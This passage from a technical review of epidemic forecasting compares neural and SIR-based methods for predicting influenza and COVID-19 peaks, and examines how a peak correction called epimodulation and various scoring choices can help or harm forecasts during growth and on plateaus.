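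In tests on past seasons and in use at the hospitals in 2023 and 2024, the forecasts indicated the peak's date about a month ahead and were highly accurate two weeks ahead. Forecasts of the peak's height became informative only about ten days before it. The date was easier to forecast than the height, as in the two simulated cities. A month's warning of the date is enough to arrange staff leave, for example, even if the hospital does not yet know how many extra beds it will need.

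### Adding SIR equations to a neural network

A neural network is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step to reduce a loss, which is usually the average squared error on past data. A network trained this way may learn to continue recent trends, just as simpler empirical models do. One remedy is to add a penalty for breaking the SIR equations:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big(\hat I_t - I_t\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u}\left[\left(\frac{d\hat S}{du} + \beta \hat S \hat I\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat I}{du} - \beta \hat S \hat I + \gamma \hat I\right)^2\right]$$

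The first sum covers the n observed days. The second covers m points in time that can extend through the forecast period, where there are no data to fit but the curve must still roughly obey the equations. The weight λ sets the penalty for departing from the equations. Training also estimates β and γ. The network must also produce a curve for the susceptible share, which nobody observes.

Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, tested such penalties on simulated epidemics. When the epidemic followed the SIR equations exactly, the forecasts were accurate even if the network received only the infected share. They were much worse when recovered people gradually lost their immunity and became susceptible again, as in an SIRS model. The network then had to estimate from infections alone how fast people were returning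 to the susceptible group, and several answers fit the same data.

Epidemiologically informed neural networks (EINNs) use two networks to combine the structure of the equations with the ability to respond to new data. The first receives only the date and learns the course of the epidemic, including the unobserved groups, under a penalty like the one above. The second receives recent surveillance data and is trained to reproduce the same course.

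Su and colleagues also tested EINNs with SIRS equations. On a simulated SIR epidemic, the EINNs had the second-lowest error of the methods compared. On real influenza data, their RMSE was 0.030, worse than ARIMA's 0.022, and they put the peak 14 weeks too early on average. The equations helped when they described the data well, and simulated data can easily be generated to fit them.

### SpatialEpiBench

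SpatialEpiBench tests these additions much more widely. Lyu and colleagues collected 11 datasets, nine daily and two weekly, mostly on COVID-19 in the United States. They evaluated 11 spatiotemporal methods, neural networks that forecast each region from its own history and that of its neighbours. Many of these were designed for other purposes, such as forecasting traffic. They compared the networks with ARIMA, DLinear (a simple model of trend and season) and persistence. They forecast up to four weeks ahead and retrained the networks from scratch every eight time steps.

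Every method beat persistence less than half the time. Lyu and colleagues then added four kinds of epidemic knowledge, or "priors", to the networks:

| Prior | What it changes | Reduction in RMSE where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Adds a correction for the day of the week or the week of the year | Sometimes over 20% |
| Filter | Leaves zeros and extreme values out of training | Sometimes over 20% |
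| Epidemic equations | Trains a side branch that forecasts with transmission equations | Often 5–15% |
| EINN | Trains an EINN alongside and penalises disagreement with its forecast | Often 5–15% |

No prior helped everywhere, and adding one to a network made it worse more often than it helped. When Lyu and colleagues picked the best combination for each method and dataset, the RMSE fell by 9% on average. This figure is optimistic because a forecaster would have to know in advance which combination to use. Many methods still did worse than persistence.

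The side branch comes in three versions. Two use the SIR equations, one with counts and the other with rates per person, so the susceptible pool shrinks as forecast infections accumulate. The third multiplies current cases by estimated rates of spread within and between regions. It has no susceptible pool, so it cannot produce a peak through depletion. In all three, the penalty applies to the side branch's own forecast, so it can influence what the network learns but does not force the main forecast to turn down. The EINN prior has a more direct effect because it penalises the gap between the two forecasts.

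The filter could harm forecasts of peaks because it excludes values far outside the middle half of the data. If the middle half of a region's daily counts lies between 200 and 600, a common version of this rule would exclude everything above 1,200, whether it came from a reporting backlog or a real wave. In the data on COVID-19 hospital admissions, almost 10% of values counted as outliers. A network that never trains on the highest counts may have a lower average error and still forecast peaks poorly.

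Lyu and colleagues also scored the forecasts during outbreaks, which they define as periods when counts are rising significantly. All but two methods did significantly worse than persistence, with errors up to 12% higher, and all of them forecast far too low. A prior that bends forecasts downwards can hardly help while counts are rising. The outbreak scores therefore show that the networks respond too slowly to growth, but not how well SIR equations work when growth ends.

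### EpiNode's peak errors

Su and colleagues developed EpiNode after finding that penalties and several other ways of combining networks with equations failed. In EpiNode, neural networks supply each week's rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity, and SIRS equations use those rates to produce the forecast. The forecast therefore always follows the equations, whereas a network trained with a penalty can depart from them.

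EpiNode splits past infections into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. It continues the trend in a straight line, repeats the seasonal cycle and sets the remainder to its average. The networks use these three series to determine how the rates change. The straight-line trend and repeated season caused trouble earlier, but here they affect the rates in the equations instead of the forecast directly. Even with a rising transmission rate, infections can still peak as susceptible people run out.

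The main test on real data used influenza-like illness in one of ten US regions, in the Southeast. Su and colleagues trained each method on the first 70% of three years of weekly data and forecast the remaining 11 months or so. EpiNode's RMSE was 0.0093, less than half that of the next-best method in their main comparison. The errors at the peak were as follows, with the standard deviation between training runs after the ± sign:

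| Method | Error in peak date (weeks) | Error in peak height |
|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0 ± 0.7 | −0.018 |
| TimeMixer++ (neural network without epidemic equations) | +1 | −0.004 |
| EINN, original equations | +3 ± 13 | −0.018 |
| EINN, SIRS equations | −14 ± 9 | −0.063 |
| ARIMA | +28 | −0.057 |

The heights appear to be shares of doctor visits, so EpiNode's peak was about 1.8 percentage points too low. TimeMixer++ came closer to the true height, but its forecasts were less accurate away from the peak. ARIMA and four other methods placed the peak exactly 28 weeks too late. Their forecasts probably had no real peak and were highest in their final week.

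EpiNode's error of zero weeks in an 11-month forecast comes from one season in one region. The ± 0.7 measures how much the result varied when Su and colleagues retrained the same model, not how much it might vary from winter to winter. In two other regions, with less regular seasons, EpiNode was less accurate around the surge. The comparison also leaves out persistence and last year's curve. Last year's curve would be a natural baseline for a method that repeats a seasonal cycle.

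EpiNode also did well on simulated epidemics, with the lowest RMSE on all four sets. Given only the first 10% of the data from the SIR epidemic, which ended well before the peak, it predicted the peak one time step early and too low by 5.9% of the population. Su and colleagues note that small errors in growth accumulate over a forecast and matter most near turning points.

### Training on simulated outbreaks

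A simulator can also generate millions of complete outbreaks, each with a rise, a peak and a decline, to train a neural network. The network can then learn what tends to follow a given stretch of data without any built-in equations. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* uses simulated outbreaks more simply. It searches a large library of them for stretches that resemble the latest data and forecasts from what came next. The results were competitive with those of models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

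In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states. They used no COVID-19 data for training. They trained some models on about 2 million examples of other respiratory diseases, some on about 9 million simulated examples, and some on both. For every week from June 2020 to December 2022, each model used the most recent 20 weeks of cases to forecast the next four.

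All eight models in the comparison beat persistence, with MAE 7% to 22% lower and WIS 23% to 37% lower. Models trained on simulated outbreaks did better than those trained on real data from other diseases, and models trained on both did best.

The difference remained when Osthus and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of examples, so quantity alone doesn't explain it. They also trained a separate program to tell real data on other diseases from simulated data, then gave it COVID-19 data. It classified more than 90% of the COVID-19 examples as simulated. The COVID-19 data evidently looked more like the simulated outbreaks than like past influenza seasons, which helps explain why past seasons are a poor guide to a new disease.

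At the top of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, the models that received total cases forecast a level or slightly falling curve. Versions that forecast each variant separately and added up the results correctly forecast a steep fall. Across all states, the variant-based versions were clearly better just before and during declines. During rises they were about as good as the others, or slightly worse when measured by MAE. Adding up variants is similar to adding up sub-epidemics, but genetic sequencing identifies the separate waves, so the forecaster doesn't have to infer them from a single curve.

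This advantage would be smaller in practice because sequencing results arrive late. Osthus and colleagues used final data and say that forecasters could not have run the variant-based versions in real time. They compared the models with the hub's ensemble for July 2020 to December 2021, and four of the models had a lower WIS. But the ensemble's teams worked with incomplete data, and the comparison ends before the Omicron peak. The simulator was developed after the pandemic began, so knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced the simulated outbreaks.

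### Why the results differ

SpatialEpiBench found that most neural networks lose to persistence, while all of Osthus and colleagues' transformers beat it. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiNode, influenza test | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Latest 100 days or weeks | About two years from one region | Millions of examples from other outbreaks |
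| Forecast length | Up to 28 days or 4 weeks | About 11 months | Up to 4 weeks |
| Forecast dates | Many | One | Every week for two and a half years |
| Compared with persistence | Yes | No | Yes |

The amount of training data is probably the most important difference for forecasting peaks. The latest 100 days of data may not include the end of a wave, so a network trained on them has little basis for forecasting a decline. SIR equations can produce a decline, but the network must still estimate the transmission rate and the susceptible population from those 100 days. The transformers were trained on a great many outbreaks, including their declines, before they were used to forecast COVID-19.

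A longer history isn't always enough, however. When Lyu and colleagues doubled the history to 200 observations for five datasets, the best method's error fell for two, stayed the same for two and rose for one. Doubling the days from one epidemic may add only one more peak, and an older peak may reflect a different variant or different restrictions.

Daily data are also harder to forecast. They contain weekend dips, days with no reports and backlogs reported all at once, and a network can wrongly treat any of these as a change in trend. Osthus and colleagues used weekly totals and expect that their models might fail on daily data, because none of the simulated outbreaks had weekday effects. Lyu and colleagues found that many methods' errors relative to persistence fell by 10% to 25% when they excluded zeros and outliers from the scores.

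EpiNode's result is harder to compare with the others because its 11-month forecast covers a whole winter. Persistence would do badly over that period, since the forecast began near the start of a new wave. EpiNode's settings were also tuned for each dataset, whereas Su and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings. Its low error could therefore reflect tuning and a regular season as well as the SIRS equations. Separating these effects would require running EpiNode every week through several seasons and regions, giving the competing methods the same tuning, and measuring the peak errors each time.

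## What a peak correction costs away from the peak

Gibson and colleagues write that epimodulation clearly improved forecasts around peaks and did not reduce accuracy for any region, period or forecast horizon. UT Austin also says accuracy did not fall at "non-peak times". But the depletion factor is never above 1, so it can only lower a forecast, which makes a forecast that is already too low worse. A forecaster may therefore still need to consider what stage the epidemic has reached before applying the correction.

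A forecast that is too high can also get worse if the cut is too large. A factor m turns a forecast ŷ into mŷ, and the new forecast is closer to the outcome y only if

$$y < \frac{1+m}{2}\,\hat{y}$$

A 20% cut (m = 0.8) therefore helps only if the outcome is more than 10% below the original forecast.

### Forecasts made during growth

In week 3 of the invented series, admissions had just risen by 70 to 220. Here is the forecast that repeats this increase, with and without the θ of 0.00025 that worked so well in week 6:

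| Week | Outcome | Straight line | Error | Corrected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 310 | 290 | 20 | 270 | 40 |
| 5 | 410 | 360 | 50 | 306 | 104 |
| 6 | 500 | 430 | 70 | 328 | 172 |
| 7 | 550 | 500 | 50 | 337 | 213 |
| MAE | | | 47.5 | | 132 |

The straight-line forecast was already too low, and the correction nearly triples its error. A hospital that prepared for 337 admissions in week 7 would have received 550.

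Real forecasts can also be too low at this stage. Australia's COVID-19 forecasts from two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high. In the mpox simulations, the earliest forecasts from the attack-rate and sigmoid models also tended to be too low.

Gibson and colleagues' fitting method avoids this harm in a first wave because θ stays at zero until growth slows. In later waves, the forecaster starts with a positive θ learned from the earlier ones. The next table gives the MAE of four-week forecasts made at different points before the peak in week 7. The θ of 0.00017 was fitted to a complete earlier wave.

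| Forecast made in week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 85 | 48 | 45 | 143 | 235 | 111 |
| Corrected, θ = 0.00025 | 128 | 132 | 113 | 73 | 33 | 96 |
| Corrected, θ = 0.00017 | 115 | 108 | 72 | 34 | 56 | 77 |

The larger θ cuts the average error by 14%, even though it makes the forecasts from three of the five weeks much worse. The smaller θ cuts the average error by 31% but more than doubles the error of the forecast made in week 3, four weeks before the peak, when a hospital still has time to find extra staff.

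### High plateaus and quiet weeks

The correction also makes forecasts worse when an epidemic levels off without declining. Suppose admissions stay at 500 a week and the base forecast correctly predicts this. With a θ of 0.00025, the corrected forecasts for the next four weeks are 441, 389, 344 and 303. The last is 39% too low, and the MAE rises from 0 to 131. If admissions stay at 10 a week, the corrected forecast for the fourth week is 9.9, which is only 1% too low.

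For a steady count c, the corrected forecast h weeks ahead is too low by

$$c\left(1 - e^{-\theta h c}\right) \approx \theta h c^2$$

The approximation holds while θhc is small. The error grows roughly with the square of the count, because a higher count means both a bigger percentage cut and more admissions to cut. At 50 admissions a week, the fourth week's forecast is only 2.4 admissions too low.

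Off-season losses are therefore small partly because the correction does very little when counts are low, but MAE would make them look small anyway. A correction that halved every forecast of 10 would add only 5 admissions to the error, which would hardly show next to winter errors of 100 or more. A good average over all non-peak weeks is weak evidence that a correction is safe, because most of those weeks may be quiet, while the harm occurs during growth and on high plateaus.

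### Epimodulation's results outside peaks

For COVID-19, Gibson and colleagues found that the correction helped noticeably only around peaks. When they corrected the hub's ensemble, the effect in other weeks was mostly neutral. But each weekly result for the ensemble averages all fifty states and all horizons, so improvements in states near their peak could hide losses in states where admissions were still climbing.

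Their results table also contains exceptions to the claim that nothing got worse. One week ahead, the corrected COVID-19 spline had an MAE 2.0% higher than the uncorrected one, while ARIMA and Holt-Winters improved by 3.9% and 5.7%. The correction improved the COVID-19 spline in 50 of 53 regions (94.3%), but not in the other three. The one-week loss is only 0.4 admissions per forecast, but that is an average over three years and doesn't show what happened during growth.

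Gibson and colleagues define the influenza peak as November 1, 2022, to March 1, 2023, about 17 of the 71 weeks in the test. If every week counts equally, a rough estimate of the improvement in the remaining weeks is 2% or less for ARIMA and Holt-Winters and about 15% for the spline. Nearly all the benefit for ARIMA and Holt-Winters therefore came during the peak. Their average improvement in the other weeks is so small that it could easily combine losses in some weeks with gains in others.

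Four months is also long for a peak. National influenza admissions peaked in early December 2022, so most of the period came after the peak. Forecasts tend to be too high at that stage, and lowering them usually helps.

The ensemble test is a better check on the growth phase because its peak periods are the nine weeks immediately before each of four major peaks. The correction still reduced the MAE over those weeks, which is evidence that it helps on average before a peak. Forecasts early in the nine weeks may nonetheless have got worse, as they did in the invented series, which also improved on average.

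### Choosing the peak afterwards

A forecaster can't know that a given week is one of the nine before a peak. Gibson and colleagues chose these periods after seeing the data, and this choice favours forecasts that predict a downturn.

Suppose admissions have reached 500 and are rising on ten occasions. A month later, they have climbed to 700 on seven of those occasions and have peaked and fallen to 400 on the other three. A forecaster who always predicts 700 has an MAE of 90, and one who always predicts 400 has an MAE of 210. If an evaluator scores only the three occasions that turned out to be peaks, the forecaster who always predicts 400 has a perfect score and the other is wrong by 300 every time.

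In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied the same problem for extreme events such as storms and financial crises. They simulated outcomes with a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. They compared the best possible forecast, which gives the predictable part exactly, with one that always gives the long-run average and a deliberately bad one that adds 2.5 to the best forecast.

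| Forecast | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The exaggerated forecast is the best on extreme outcomes but by far the worst overall. An extreme outcome usually includes a large unpredictable part, so even the forecast that is best overall tends to be too low. When the outcome is 2, for example, that forecast averages 0.67.

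Evaluating forecasts only on the weeks with the highest counts favours those that are too high. Evaluating them only at turning points favours those that bend down, as epimodulation makes forecasts do, so its results for peak periods probably overstate its benefit. Also reporting results for the other weeks doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues, grouping forecasts by what happened biases the evaluation. The improvements over the whole test period are more reliable evidence because they include every week.

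*Fusing meteorological factors and baidu search index with an adapted deformtime model* (Shen, Xiong and Sun, 2026) measured a similar trade-off in a neural network that forecasts the percentage of medical visits in Beijing that are for influenza-like illness. Counting peak weeks three times as much as quiet weeks in training lowered the MAE at peaks from 2.19 to 2.09 percentage points but raised the overall mean squared error from 0.555 to 0.573. Both changes are small, and the peak result comes from only five weeks. Persistence did far better in those weeks, with an MAE of 0.78, apparently because they fell mostly on a long, flat peak, and the ranking might have been very different on a steeper one.

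An evaluator can avoid the problem by grouping forecasts according to what forecasters knew at the time. One could, for example, score every forecast made after three weeks of rising admissions, whether or not a peak followed. If the forecasts come with probabilities, Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that give more weight to high values, such as

$$\int_r^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

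F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and the indicator is 1 if the outcome was z or lower and 0 otherwise. The threshold r could be the number of admissions a hospital can handle. This score penalises false alarms as well as missed surges, because it also counts times when admissions stay below r. In the simulation, with r set at the top 5% of outcomes, the best forecast scored 0.018 and the exaggerated one 0.575 (lower is better).

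### Scoring on a log scale

The choice of scale also affects how costly a correction looks. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. The absolute error then measures how wrong the forecast was about growth. If r is the actual average growth rate over h weeks and r̂ the forecast one,

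$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = h\,|\hat{r} - r|$$

Suppose admissions stay at 500 for four weeks. A forecaster who expects growth at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week predicts 1,113 and is wrong by 613. One who expects a decline at the same rate predicts 225 and is wrong by 275. Both are wrong about the growth rate by the same amount, and both have an error of 0.8 on the log scale. Measured in admissions, however, the high forecast has more than twice the error of the low one, so measuring error this way favors methods that lower forecasts.

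The scale can even reverse a ranking. These are the log-scale errors for the same forecasts from the invented series:

| Forecast made in week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Corrected, θ = 0.00025 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Measured in admissions, the corrected forecasts are better on average (96 versus 111). On the log scale they are worse, because the early weeks count as much as the later ones. The smaller θ of 0.00017 beats the straight line on both scales, but its advantage shrinks from 31% in admissions to about 10% on the log scale.

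Bosse and colleagues found similar shifts in forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries. On the ordinary scale, forecasts that kept rising after a peak added a lot to a model's average score. On the log scale, these forecasts mattered less, and failures to predict a new rise from low numbers mattered more. The ranking of models changed noticeably, although the hub's ensemble stayed on top. Gibson and colleagues measured their retrospective improvements in numbers of admissions, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain on a log scale.

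Log scores have their own weakness near zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. A forecast of 3 admissions when there are none then has about the same error as a forecast of 4,000 when there are 1,000. Adding 10 instead reduces the error of the first forecast from 1.39 to 0.26. A hospital short of beds cares about the number of patients, while an agency watching for the start of a wave may care more about growth. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the original and log scales.

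### Fitting theta by phase

The most direct remedy would be to use a small θ during growth and a larger one near the peak, as Gibson and colleagues suggest. In the invented series, making no correction through week 4 and setting θ to 0.00025 from week 5 gives an average MAE of 57, compared with 77 for the best constant value in the table. Switching a week too early or too late raises the average to about 70, which is still better than the constant value. Switching two weeks early raises it to 87, and switching two weeks late brings no benefit before the peak.

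A plausible rule is to switch when the weekly increase first shrinks. In this series that happens in week 6, so the forecaster would switch one week late. With real data, a late report or a holiday could trigger the switch in the middle of the growth phase.

*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that different phases of an outbreak need different models. It compared 11 forecasting models on a collection of more than 10,000 outbreaks of 13 diseases. Exponential smoothing did best before the peak, and a transformer neural network did best after it. A simpler type of neural network did well in both phases, which might suit a forecaster who doesn't know whether the peak has passed.

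The comparison is less certain because they divide each WIS by the actual count. Bosse and colleagues warn against dividing scores by the outcome, since it can reward forecasts that don't reflect what the forecaster believes. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 100 or 400. Forecasts of 100 and 400 both have an average error of 150, but dividing each error by the outcome gives averages of 0.375 and 1.5, respectively. Such a score favours low forecasts, so it would also favour a correction that lowers them.

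### Pooling regions

Gibson and colleagues fitted θ separately in each region. They suggest a hierarchical model, which would draw each region's θ towards a shared average, but they haven't tested one. Any pooling would have to adjust for the size of each region, because θ depends on the scale of the counts.

Sharing data between places has worked well in other forecasting models. In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a hospital admissions series with only one typical influenza season. They added two older data sources and trained a model made of many small decision trees on all three sources and many locations together. Flusion, which combined this model with two others, came first in FluSight in 2023–24. When Ray and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that joint training was the main reason for its success.

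Pooling would probably make θ less erratic, especially in small states. It could also help in the first wave of a new disease if some regions peak early enough for their data to improve the estimate for others. But a pooled θ is still an average over growth, peak and decline, so it would barely reduce the harm during growth unless the forecaster also fitted it by phase.

### Wider intervals

Gibson and colleagues applied their correction factor to every quantile of the hub's ensemble. This lowers the upper end of the prediction interval during growth, when a high upper end is most needed. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that 95% intervals already contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

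A forecaster could instead correct the median and the bottom of the interval but leave the top where it was, to allow for the possibility that growth continues. Suppose the straight-line forecast of 500 for week 7, made in week 3, has an 80% interval from 380 to 650, and the forecast of 860 for week 10, made in week 6, has one from 600 to 1,120. With a θ of 0.00025, the WIS values are:

| Forecast | Made in week 3 for week 7 | Made in week 6 for week 10 |
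|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 35 | 331 |
| Whole interval corrected | 158 | 26 |
| Top left uncorrected | 97 | 64 |

Leaving the upper end of the forecast interval uncorrected reduces the harm the correction does during growth by about half and keeps most of its benefit near the peak. The median is still too low in week 3, so this change helps only users who look at the whole interval.

Forecasters can also adjust intervals after a model has produced them. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) describes a general method that improved the accuracy and calibration of many influenza forecasts. But an adjustment based on a whole season's errors may still leave the intervals too narrow during rapid growth.

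### Mixing corrected and uncorrected forecasts

The last remedy is to average the straight line and the corrected forecast. In the invented series, an equal mix of the two, with a θ of 0.00025 for the correction, has an average MAE of 79, lower than that of either version alone. Its worst four-week forecast has an MAE of 108, compared with 132 for the corrected version and 235 for the straight line. The mix does particularly well in weeks 4 and 5, when one version is mostly too high and the other too low.

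However, a constant θ of 0.00017 does about as well, so the mix may offer little more than a weaker correction would. Two versions of the same forecast share most of their information. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) explains that combining models helps most when they contribute different information, and reports that CDC's COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model between April 2020 and November 2021. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) still describes better accuracy and consistency as the usual result of combining forecasts, and consistency is the main appeal of the mix here.

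Ideally, the corrected version would get more weight as the peak approaches. But *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* points out that slowly updated weights lag when the best model changes quickly, and weights that react faster may be unstable. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), the best weights, calculated afterwards, changed substantially from week to week. Kennedy and colleagues saw one of their COVID-19 models worsen the scores of combined forecasts by up to 50% around December, then do better than average towards the end of the season. Dropping that model in December would have meant losing its help in spring. Until someone finds a reliable early sign of the peak, equal weights are a reasonable choice.
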